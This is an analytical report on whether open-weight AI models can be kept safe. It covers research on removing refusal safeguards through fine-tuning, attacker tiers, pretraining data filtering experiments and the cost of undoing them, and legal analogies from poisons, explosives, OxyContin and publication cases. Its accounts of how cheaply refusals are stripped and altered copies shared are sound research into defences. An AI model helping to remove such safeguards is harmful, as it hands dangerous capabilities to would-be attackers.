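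The grader judged how convincing an answer looked, so a high score does not show that the instructions would work. Most of the models were also small. Initial checks on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave harm scores of up to 0.88 and 0.93, so their size had not made their refusals harder to remove. None of the models tested was close in size to Kimi K3, which is 40 times as large as the 70-billion-parameter model.

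In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue that it is far too early to dismiss technical defences, and that companies which release models should spend more on improving them. The work is young, and the results against weak attacks leave some room for progress. But a developer deciding about a release now can rely only on existing defences.

### How much does the attacker's skill matter?

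Few people know how to retrain a language model, which might seem to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks and ready-made software.
- Skilled developers can alter a model on a single machine with publicly available tools.
- Professional teams can retrain an entire model and build larger systems around it.
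- Well-resourced actors have the expertise, data, money and computing power of an AI developer.

A release gives all four the same file, and they can share altered copies with one another, so the average user's skill hardly matters. The safeguard has to withstand the most capable person who is willing to share an altered copy.

This argument has held up for small and medium-sized models. Journalists removed one model's refusals in minutes, and most users don't need to do even that, because thousands of altered copies are already in circulation. A safeguard that held for several hundred steps would not change this much, since one skilled developer could get past it and share the altered model with everyone else.

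The usual reply is that the largest models are expensive to alter and to run. Once somebody has paid to alter a model and shared it, nobody else has to pay for that work, but each person who wants to use the copy privately still needs machines that can run it. An ordinary user who downloaded an altered Kimi K3 would have no computer that could run it well enough to be practical, and a skilled developer with a single machine might not be much better off. For the largest models, then, the reply holds for ordinary users and probably for many skilled developers, at least as long as they have to run the model themselves.

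It doesn't hold for the other two groups, well-resourced actors and professional teams. Well-resourced actors can undo a safeguard or do without the model. Tamirisa and colleagues left such attackers out of their tests, reasoning that anyone able to spend a large part of a model's original training cost could train one without safeguards. Professional teams are the group that a durable safeguard might hinder, because they have the skill to alter a large model but perhaps not the budget to keep trying for weeks. Removing existing safeguards takes far less time than that, and Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars.

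Ordinary users could also avoid the cost of running a large model if somebody else ran it for them. The self-described Nazi whom Tech Against Terrorism found was already selling access to an altered model. A seller who did this with one of the largest models would need a lot of computing power, probably rented, and a way to take payment. Hosting companies, payment firms and the police would then have something to shut down, which they don't have when the model is a file on someone's own computer. A model's large size can therefore restore a little of the control its developer gave up by releasing it.

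If small models keep catching up at the pace Epoch AI measured, this protection will last about a year. After that, an ordinary user will be able to run a copy, already altered by someone else, of a model about as capable as today's largest. Tse and colleagues cite *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) for evidence that safeguards hold back more dangerous ability in larger models, so an attacker gains more by removing them.

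## Can a model be kept from learning the dangerous material, and how long would that hold?

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model that material instead of uncovering what it already knows. In the best-known test, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. However, the computing power to undo it would still cost about $200 or less.

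### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One model was trained on the full data, and the others on data without texts related to biological weapons.

The researchers' filter has two stages. A simple program first looks for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely each text is to be hazardous. The blocklist might flag a notice asking people to cover their coughs because it mentions pathogens, but the classifier should let it through.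 Because the classifier reads so few documents, it used about 0.83% as much computing power as the training. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

The researchers often didn't use the classifier. Their "strong" filter removed every document that matched the blocklist, which was 8.42% of the main training documents and 9.36% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. Their "weak" filter treated the main documents the same way but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed 4.96%. With both filters, the researchers discarded a lot of harmless biology to make sure they caught the dangerous material.

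The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from the WMDP test. Models can sometimes guess the right option from patterns in the answers, so the researchers also used a version that doesn't list the options. On that version the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with circuit breakers. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, language and subjects other than biology. They had stopped training the unfiltered model once it got half of the hazardous questions right, so it was not an expert itself.

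The researchers then tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and report that the filtered models resisted throughout. They also retrained the models on Wikipedia articles, which quickly made circuit breakers ineffective but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions unchanged. Unlike the unlearned models that Qi and colleagues tested, the filtered models apparently had no hidden knowledge to recover.

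The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes a co-author saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That claim is stronger than the paper's own, since O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed to recover the lost performance. Rosati and colleagues have since tested the Deep Ignorance models and argue that their resistance may have little to do with missing knowledge, though those tests lasted only 293 steps.

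### What happens when the user supplies the text

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous material that is included in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous papers and asked filtered models each question with and without the summary. The models did well when they were given the summary. This matters because many people now use models that search the web, and no company can block the search results when the model runs on a private machine.

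Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it harder for the model to use the summary, even when the summary contained the answer. The combination also resisted the other attacks better than either defence alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the summaries, every defence failed. They also tried training on machine-written documents, a technique for changing what a model believes, and reported a negative result.

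The researchers made the reading test easy enough for a layperson to answer with the summary in hand, so a good score shows only that the model can find a fact in a paragraph. Somebody planning an attack would need the model to choose among many papers, notice what they leave out and explain why an experiment had failed. A model that had never learned the field might be much worse at that, but the researchers didn't test this.

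### Which subjects can a filter remove?

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company filtered out certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI reused a filter built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had made a difference, they trained gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini to stop refusing and compared them on biology. o4-mini is a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. gpt-oss-120b did about as well as its general ability would predict.

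The two models may have differed in other ways too, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the result is easy to believe, because a model trained on half of a library's biology books will learn a good deal of biology. The result also makes it less likely that gpt-oss answered the dangerous questions in BioTIER wrongly simply because it had never learned the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on the details, and that developers' published reports often leave out how much data a filter removed, which makes comparisons difficult.

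*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a modest success at Anthropic with a filter for the same kinds of weapons. The filter lowered a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other subjects. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. The researchers had compared six ways of recognising hazardous documents. The most accurate was too expensive to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. With this second check, the filter no longer lowered the hazardous score. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the machine-written documents on which they had compared the classifiers. A developer may discover such a mistake only after paying for a full training run. The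 researchers did not test whether the filter's effect would survive fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific or engineering field from the training data has produced more durable safeguards than removing niche topics within one. Filtering does little about general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up a bad attitude almost anywhere. The International AI Safety Report (2026) also finds that filters work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

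If that is right, poisons and explosives may be harder to withhold than virology, though none of these experiments tested this inference. Expertise in virology is spread over thousands of papers with a distinctive vocabulary, and a model trained on only the few that slip past a filter will still lack that expertise. The fact that a common substance is poisonous fits in one sentence, which may appear in detective novels, court reports, encyclopedias and safety leaflets. If a filter catches 99% of the copies of a sentence that appears 10,000 times in the training data, the model will still be trained on the other 100.

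A developer could instead remove everything about toxic substances, but those texts also cover medicine, farming and household safety. A model trained without them couldn't tell a parent which substances to keep out of a child's reach.

How widely a text is published matters as well as its length. An obscure set of instructions that appears in only three documents should be easy to filter out, provided the filter detects it. Short, widely printed information is hard to filter, but failing to withhold it does less damage because anyone can look it up. Filtering is probably most useful for knowledge that is specialised, scattered and hard to acquire without years of study, which describes virology much better than the lethal dose of a common drug.

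### Do filters hold better in larger models?

The Deep Ignorance models are very small by current standards. Several studies have since examined whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow, but most use even smaller models because each model has to be trained from scratch.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole medical documents and, separately, removing only the medical words and phrases within documents. At the largest size, the word-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The word-filtered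 model often answered health questions with nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The word-filtered model also learned easily to refuse medical questions while answering others. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones, which would be a serious drawback in a real product.

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge at release can still learn it through further training. To bring the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered one, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many training tokens after word filtering as after the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Deep Ignorance, which also removed whole documents, reported a tenfold advantage. The two studies differ in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the tenfold figure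 may not carry over to other filters.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the model's ignorance more durable. They also used medicine as the test topic, and removed the most medical fifth of the training data. They then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many million medical tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

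| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Word filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression lasted 20 times as long as document filtering alone. It did little damage to the model's general ability but some to its ability in biology. Its advantage grew with the size of the model, while document filtering alone worked no better in larger models. But the amounts of text are small, since a hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel and two million would fill one shelf. The result is also new, and the researchers had to use a gentler setting for the largest model.

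Another approach lets the developer keep the knowledge without releasing it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules to a model during training and steer most of what it learns about virology, computer security or nuclear physics into a separate module for each subject. With a module removed, the model performs much like one trained on filtered data. A company could offer the complete model to approved scientists on its own servers and publish the weights without the virology module. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the researchers tested whether fine-tuning could restore the removed knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more would restore some of it.

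Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. Leaving them out hurt performance on viral proteins more in the larger models and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance at every size. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

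Many developers already filter their training data. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the released models trained on filtered data, along with two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. Meta credits the combination of data filtering, refusal training and external guardrails for its Muse Spark model reliably refusing requests about biological and chemical weapons, which doesn't show how much the filtering contributes. The company released an open-weight version with 816 billion parameters in October 2026, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. That is more than 100 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models, the largest language models in any of these experiments.

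### The cost of undoing a filter

A filter on such a large model would be much use only if the effort needed to get around it grew fast enough with model size. A rough calculation shows how fast it would have to grow.

This estimate assumes that undoing the filter costs $200 at 7 billion parameters. If a developer wants the cost to stay above $10,000 for three years, it has to start higher, because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 2.7 times as much after three years (1.4³), so the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 to undo today. Better algorithms may also reduce the computing power an attacker needs, perhaps threefold a year. Together, the two trends would lower the cost 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold over three years, so the safeguard would have to cost about $740,000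 to undo today.

A simple formula for the effect of size is

*C* = *C*₀ (*N*/*N*₀)^*k*

Here *C* is the cost of undoing the safeguard on a model with *N* parameters, and *C*₀ is the known cost of $200 for a model with *N*₀ = 7 billion parameters. The exponent *k* describes how steeply the cost rises with model size. If *k* is 1, doubling the model's size doubles the cost, and if *k* is 2, it quadruples the cost.

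A model with 700 billion parameters is 100 times as large as the one in the experiment, so undoing its safeguard would cost 100^*k* times as much. The cost has to rise 137-fold to reach $27,000, which takes a *k* of about 1.07, and about 3,700-fold to reach $740,000, which takes a *k* of about 1.78. If *k* were exactly 1, undoing the safeguard would cost $20,000 today. The cost would fall below $10,000 in about two years at the slower rate, and in six months at the faster one.

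The experiments give a rough idea of *k*. One training step takes about twice as much computing on a model twice as large, so *k* is close to 1 if large and small models need the same number of tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi's results imply a *k* of about 0.9 for document filtering, 1.2 for word filtering and 1.8 for suppression during training. For the protein models, Maiwald and colleagues' figures imply a *k* between 1.2 and 1.5 from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, but between 0.7 and 1.2 from 650 million up. Ordinary filtering therefore has a reasonable chance of meeting the easier target but probably misses the harder one. Suppression might meet both. But these predictions assume that a trend among small models continues to a model more than 200 times as large as any of them.

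The $200 is also probably too high. Maiwald and colleagues put a single successful attack on Deep Ignorance at about ten hours on one advanced processor, or $50. The original researchers ran four attacks, which together took about 34 processor-hours and would cost $170 at the same price, so the higher figure may count all four. Starting from $50, the required values of *k* go up:

| Cost of undoing the filter at 7 billion parameters | *k* needed if costs fall 1.4-fold a year | *k* needed if costs fall 4.2-fold a year |
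|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.07 | 1.78 |
| $50 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

The design of current models makes things worse for the defender. Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, and the computing needed for each token depends mostly on the smaller number. If 42 billion is the right size for the formula, Muse Spark is 6 times the size of the Deep Ignorance model instead of more than 100 times. Even starting from $200, *k* would then have to be about 2.7 or 4.6. The attacker still needs enough memory to hold the whole model, so the right size is probably somewhere between 42 billion and 816 billion. CNA reports that two high-end desktop computers are enough to run Muse Spark, although fine-tuning takes more.

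However, none of these figures includes the cost of finding the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle and might take tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. They base this on the cost of producing WMDP, whose material is fairly harmless. If they are right, undoing a virology filter could already cost more than $10,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters. The cost of finding the texts would not fall as computing gets cheaper, nor would it rise with the size of the model. This obstacle hardly exists for protein models, because most of the sequences are in public databases. And a collection of texts, like an altered model, needs to be put together only once if whoever does it is willing to share it.

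The rate of decline is uncertain too. The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms is an estimate for training models from scratch, and fine-tuning may not improve at the same pace.

A larger uncertainty is what counts as undoing the filtering. In these experiments, a model has recovered when it matches an unfiltered one on a test. The tests measure knowledge of medicine, predictions about viral proteins or answers to questions that are only close to the dangerous kind. A model could pass such a test long before it could help with the practical problems of making a weapon, so restoring the dangerous ability may take more work than the experiments suggest. It may also take less, if the model becomes useful for one particular task before its overall score recovers. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to actual biological risk.

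The cost of training a new model also limits what any safeguard can achieve, since nobody will pay more than that to repair an existing one. The attack on Deep Ignorance used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. If that attack cost $50, training the whole model again would cost about $90,000, so no safeguard could make a model of this size cost $740,000 to restore. A model 100 times as large, trained on the same amount of text, would cost about $9 million to train. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, that drops below $10,000 in less than five years, and even a perfect safeguard would be worthless by then. If they fall only 1.4-fold a year, it takes about 20 years. The limit may be lower in practice, since an attacker interested in virology doesn't need to reproduce the model's unrelated abilities.

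### What a delay is worth

Each time a developer makes a safeguard ten times as expensive to undo, it gains another 6.8 years before the cost falls to a given level, or 1.6 years at the faster rate. The filter only postpones the harm unless people use that time to build other defences. In three years, a government could require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and what they are buying. It could also pay for better detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production. A model that lost its filter after that would be less dangerous, because its user would face more obstacles outside the computer.

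Some of that work could go into controlling access to dangerous data. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models became good at predicting the proteins of a virus family only after training on that family, and that training on other families was not enough. They take this as encouraging for such controls. The controls would work best for results that scientists have not yet published, since a database that anyone can copy is as hard to recall as a released model.

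The $10,000 target is modest. That sum will not deter a group that can pay for a laboratory, equipment and staff. It would mainly discourage people with little money, who would often lack a laboratory too, and only until someone better funded restored the knowledge and shared the result.

The delay also ends when another developer releases an equally capable model without a filter, because an attacker would then have no reason to add the missing knowledge to the filtered one. Virology would stay out of reach for three years only if every developer of a comparable open-weight model filtered it out, including those whose current models answer almost any biology question.

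## How far does the comparison with dangerous goods sold openly go?

Asking every developer to filter out virology assumes that preventing misuse is the developer's job, which some defenders of open release dispute. Shops sell kitchen knives, cleaning chemicals and fertiliser, and a few buyers use them to hurt people. When someone is stabbed, the courts punish the attacker, and hardly anyone blames the knife maker. These defenders think general-purpose AI models should be treated the same way.

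Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing models' refusals, holds a version of this view. He told NPR, in the story on WXXI News, that a model is a system for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine, and that criminals use models because models are tools. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

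The argument is stronger for models than for knives in one respect, because a model supplies only text, and anyone who wants to turn that text into a weapon still needs materials, which governments can control directly. Restrictions also burden the great majority of users, who mean no harm. Lawmakers take that concern seriously even for explosives. When the US Congress passed its explosives law in 1970, it declared that it did not want to put "undue or unnecessary" burdens on law-abiding people who use explosives in mining, farming or industry. The declaration appears in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, next to rules that forbid dealing in explosives without a licence.

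So open sale doesn't always mean sale without conditions. How well the comparison fits a released model depends on four features of the product:

1. Can the seller refuse or record a buyer?
2. Can the maker make the product less dangerous?
3. Can the maker recall it?
4. Can a buyer copy it for nothing?

Kitchen knives are a poor comparison for AI models, because one knife can do only limited harm and blunting it would make it useless. Governments have restricted poisons, explosives and addictive drugs more tightly than knives.

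### Arsenic in Victorian Britain

In the early 19th century, British farmers used arsenic on their sheep and manufacturers used it as a pigment. Some people also used it to commit murder. The UK's *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* begins by stating that unrestricted sale "facilitates the Commission of Crime".

The UK Parliament regulated arsenic sales rather than banning them. The Act's main provisions covered all colourless arsenic compounds. Before handing any over, a seller had to write down the quantity, the date, the stated purpose, and the buyer's name, address and occupation, and both seller and buyer had to sign the entry. A buyer the seller didn't know had to bring a witness who knew them both, and children could not buy arsenic. Sellers who broke the rules and buyers who lied faced a fine of up to £20. Medicines on a doctor's prescription were exempt, as were wholesale orders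 from shops.

Sellers also had to colour the arsenic with soot or indigo, which made it harder to mistake for flour or to slip into food unnoticed. If a buyer said the colouring would spoil it for a use other than farming, the seller could sell it uncoloured, but only in lots of at least ten pounds. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is similar, with a restricted version for the public and a fuller one for approved organisations, although the Victorian seller mostly had to take the buyer's word.

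Historic UK's *Poison Panic* says many Victorians saw such rules as an attack on personal liberty, while others complained that the Act left strychnine, cyanide and many other poisons unregulated. A poisoner who didn't want to sign for arsenic could buy one of those instead. Later laws closed some of these gaps. The *Pharmacy Act 1868* created a register of poison sellers and required new ones to pass an examination.

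A buyer's signature in a pharmacy's poisons book gave the police somewhere to start and gave a would-be poisoner a reason to hesitate, though it couldn't show whether the buyer was telling the truth about what the poison was for. Signing for a model's weights wouldn't help the police much, because the person who signed can pass copies to people who didn't.

Colouring arsenic is the nearest Victorian equivalent of refusal training, because the colouring stayed with the product after the sale. A determined person could no doubt get uncoloured arsenic, but that gave them only one batch, and the next poisoner still had to buy from a shopkeeper. Someone who removes a model's refusals can give the altered copy to everyone, so later users don't have to remove the refusals themselves.

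### Chemicals for making explosives

The European Union restricts the sale of one common kind of fertiliser, although fertiliser is often used as an example in arguments for open sale. The restricted kind is an explosives precursor, a chemical with ordinary uses from which criminals can also make explosives. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying, owning or using certain precursors above a set concentration. A country may issue licences for some of them, but officials must first consider the applicant's need, criminal record and storage plans, and whether a weaker product would do.

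Sellers must check the identity and licence of every private buyer. They must ask business customers what the chemical is for and judge whether the answer fits the customer's trade. They must keep this information for 18 months. They may refuse a suspicious sale and must report it within 24 hours. The rules apply to "any supply, whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a developer could not escape similar rules by giving its weights away.

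Two of the regulation's principles would suit AI models quite well. The first is the concentration limit. In choosing which chemicals to restrict, legislators considered whether a weaker product could still serve its legitimate purposes while being much less useful for explosives. A developer who filters virology out of the training data seeks the same kind of compromise. The second is an exemption for complex mixtures that contain so little of a precursor that extracting it is "technically extremely difficult". A model could meet an equivalent standard if its dangerous knowledge were that hard to recover, but the safeguards that outsiders have tested so far fall well short.

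The regulation also requires online marketplaces to inform sellers of the rules, help them comply, and detect and report suspicious transactions, though marketplaces don't have to check buyers' identities themselves. Hugging Face could take on similar duties. The International AI Safety Report, which the NPR story cites, notes that hosting platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Such limits would make altered copies harder to find, but people could still share them elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his software available even if platforms take altered models down.

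Controls on chemicals also fail sometimes. The European Union replaced its 2013 regulation partly because criminals could still get explosives precursors, and it let the European Commission add new substances because criminals can switch quickly from one to another. Even so, every bomb maker has to obtain a physical supply, and each purchase gives a seller another chance to notice something odd. Someone who wants a model's weights may need to download them only once, so there may be only one chance to notice.

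### The redesign of OxyContin

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it could get the whole dose at once by crushing the pill, which greatly increased the danger of overdose. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August stopped shipping the old one. Patients who took the pill as intended got the same pain relief. The redesign is therefore an unusually good test of a safeguard built into a product.

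Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% in the years after the drug was redesigned in 2010 to reduce misuse. They also compared American states where misuse had been common before the redesign with states where it had been rarer. Heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in both groups until the redesign, then rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Each percentage-point drop in misuse from the redesign was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

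Alpert and colleagues estimate that the redesign may explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the additional heroin deaths roughly offset the fall in deaths from other opioids. They also cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third had switched to other drugs, and 70% of those who switched had moved to heroin. According to a Cato Institute summary, a second study, by William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, also found that heroin deaths replaced deaths from other opioids one for one.

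Some medical researchers dispute this explanation, pointing out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, so the redesign cannot have started the trend. Alpert and colleagues reply that the slow earlier rise doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010. Alpert also told the American Economic Association that the redesign might still do good later if fewer people started misusing opioids.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, looked for that benefit in data up to 2017 and did not find it. First-time admissions for drug treatment rose faster in the states most exposed to the redesign. So did deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that illegal suppliers had begun to sell, and from cocaine, which often contained fentanyl. Powell and Pacula estimate that by 2017 the redesign had more than doubled the national rate of fatal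 overdoses, but they warn that the estimate is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to a hypothetical country with no exposure to the redesign.

In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration found no robust evidence that reformulating OxyContin had meaningfully reduced its overall abuse, according to Citeline's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*. MDedge reports that most of the agency's outside advisers agreed that the new pill had reduced snorting and injection, but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses.

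A built-in safeguard can evidently work well on its own product without reducing the total harm. Purdue even had two advantages that an AI developer lacks. Undoing the new pill's protection took time and effort for each dose, and people used up the old pills. Weights don't run out, so a developer that publishes a safer model leaves the previous one in circulation.

Substitution may work differently for models. Many people who misuse opioids are dependent on them and will try hard to find a replacement, whereas someone idly curious about poisons may give up after a refusal. Heroin was also more dangerous than the drug it replaced, while a person who leaves a strict model for a permissive one may get worse help if the permissive model is less capable. But switching models takes almost no effort. The developers of the platform that Anthropic banned in 2026 sent their users' biology questions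 to other companies' models.

### Four features compared

| | Seller can refuse or record a buyer | Maker can make it less dangerous | Maker can recall it | Buyer can copy it for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic under the 1851 Act | Yes | Partly, by colouring it | Hardly, but buyers use it up | No |
| Explosives precursors | Yes | Partly, by diluting them | Hardly, but buyers use them up | No |
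| OxyContin | Yes, through prescriptions | Yes, for some kinds of misuse | Partly, and patients use it up | No |
| Published instructions | Rarely | Partly, by leaving things out | No | Almost |
| Released model | At the first download only | Partly, but users can undo much of it | No | Yes |

Free copying weakens the comparison most, because it also makes recalls and checks on buyers ineffective. The search engine that Weidmann mentions runs on a company's servers, where the company can remove a result, keep records or answer a court order, so it has more in common with a hosted model. A released model is more like a private copy of the search engine and everything it can find.

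Of the items in the table, published instructions most resemble a released model. If that is the better comparison, the law on dangerous publications is a more useful guide than the law on poisons.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 an American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal court to block publication under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information on the design of nuclear weapons. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources, and the magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. Judge Warren granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), though he believed no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

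Warren thought that the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster, by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not think it would let anybody build one at home, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. In today's terms, he was worried about uplift for a well-resourced actor. He also found that some of the concepts were not in public sources, and that picking out the relevant public facts and asking the right questions had taken skill. A model does this sort of work for its user when it gathers scattered facts into one clear explanation.

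The magazine's defenders had pointed out that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later anyway. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal with weapons of mass destruction, which is also the best argument for a filter that lasts only a few years. He decided the case on the difference between the two possible mistakes, since a court can later correct a wrongful restriction on the press but nobody can undo a nuclear war.

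His order did not keep the secret for long. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* describes how physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Then a newspaper published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret. The government gave up, and Morland's article appeared that November. The order bound one magazine, but it could not make the information scarce once others were willing to publish it. A developer who withholds virology while competitors release it is in much the same position.

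### Why intent matters

American courts rarely stop a publication in advance, but a publisher may be held liable for it afterwards. In 1993 a contract killer, James Perry, murdered three people after preparing with a 130-page manual for hit men. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises. For the purposes of the case, Paladin accepted that it had meant the book to train professional murderers, but argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it.

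The trial judge agreed with Paladin. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge considered the book repugnant but not an incitement, because it didn't command anyone to kill immediately and Perry had bought it a year before the murders. In 1997 an appeals court reversed that decision and let the relatives' claim go ahead. It held that the right to argue for breaking the law doesn't protect someone who intentionally gives detailed help with a murder (*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, excerpted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book*.

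The appeals judges were careful not to expose ordinary publishers to liability. They wrote that free speech may well rule out liability where a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that somebody could misuse the information. A film studio doesn't want viewers to copy the murders in its films, so the ruling would not make it liable if one did. Paladin was different because Perry used its book exactly as it had intended.

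Congress drew a similar line for weapons. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, somebody had posted instructions for a similar bomb online. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces the law that followed. The Senate approved a ban on teaching bomb-making in 1995, though one senator pointed out that explosives companies have to teach people how to make and use their products. In 1996 House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban, partly because of concerns about free speech, and Congress told the Justice Department to study the question instead. The Senate added the ban to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, but negotiators removed it both times. The department concluded that terrorist manuals were readily available, that criminals had used them and would again, and that a carefully written law could respect free speech. Its report later helped the ban to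 pass.

Section 842(p) of Title 18, which Congress passed in 1999, creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. The first is teaching how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, with the intent that someone use the teaching or information for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving a person such information while knowing that this person intends to use it that way. An early Senate version would have applied to anyone who knew that someone would use the information for a crime, but the second offence as enacted requires knowledge of a particular person's plans.

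A company that releases a general-purpose model to millions of people can be fairly sure that some of them will misuse it, but it doesn't want them to and doesn't know who they are. Section 842(p), as worded, would seldom apply to such a company, and the reasoning in the Paladin case would probably protect it too. Someone who altered a model and sold it to extremists as a planning aid would be in a much weaker position.

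The rest of section 842 controls explosives themselves more strictly than instructions. Under the U.S. Code, dealers may not supply people under 21 or people with serious criminal convictions, and they must record each customer's identity and intended use. A dealer who ignores these rules commits an offence even if no customer planned a crime, whereas a publisher of instructions commits one under the section only with a guilty purpose or guilty knowledge. How much the law could require of a developer therefore depends greatly on whether a released model counts as a dangerous material or as a publication.

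### A manual that answers questions

Weights are published like a book, but people use them more like an adviser. A manual contains the same words for every reader, so it can't help further if a step fails or the reader doesn't understand a term. A model can explain the term, suggest why the step failed, and adapt its advice to the user's equipment and level of education. In the Paladin case, the judges wrote that the book was so thorough it was "as if the instructor were literally present". A capable model comes much closer to that description than a book does.

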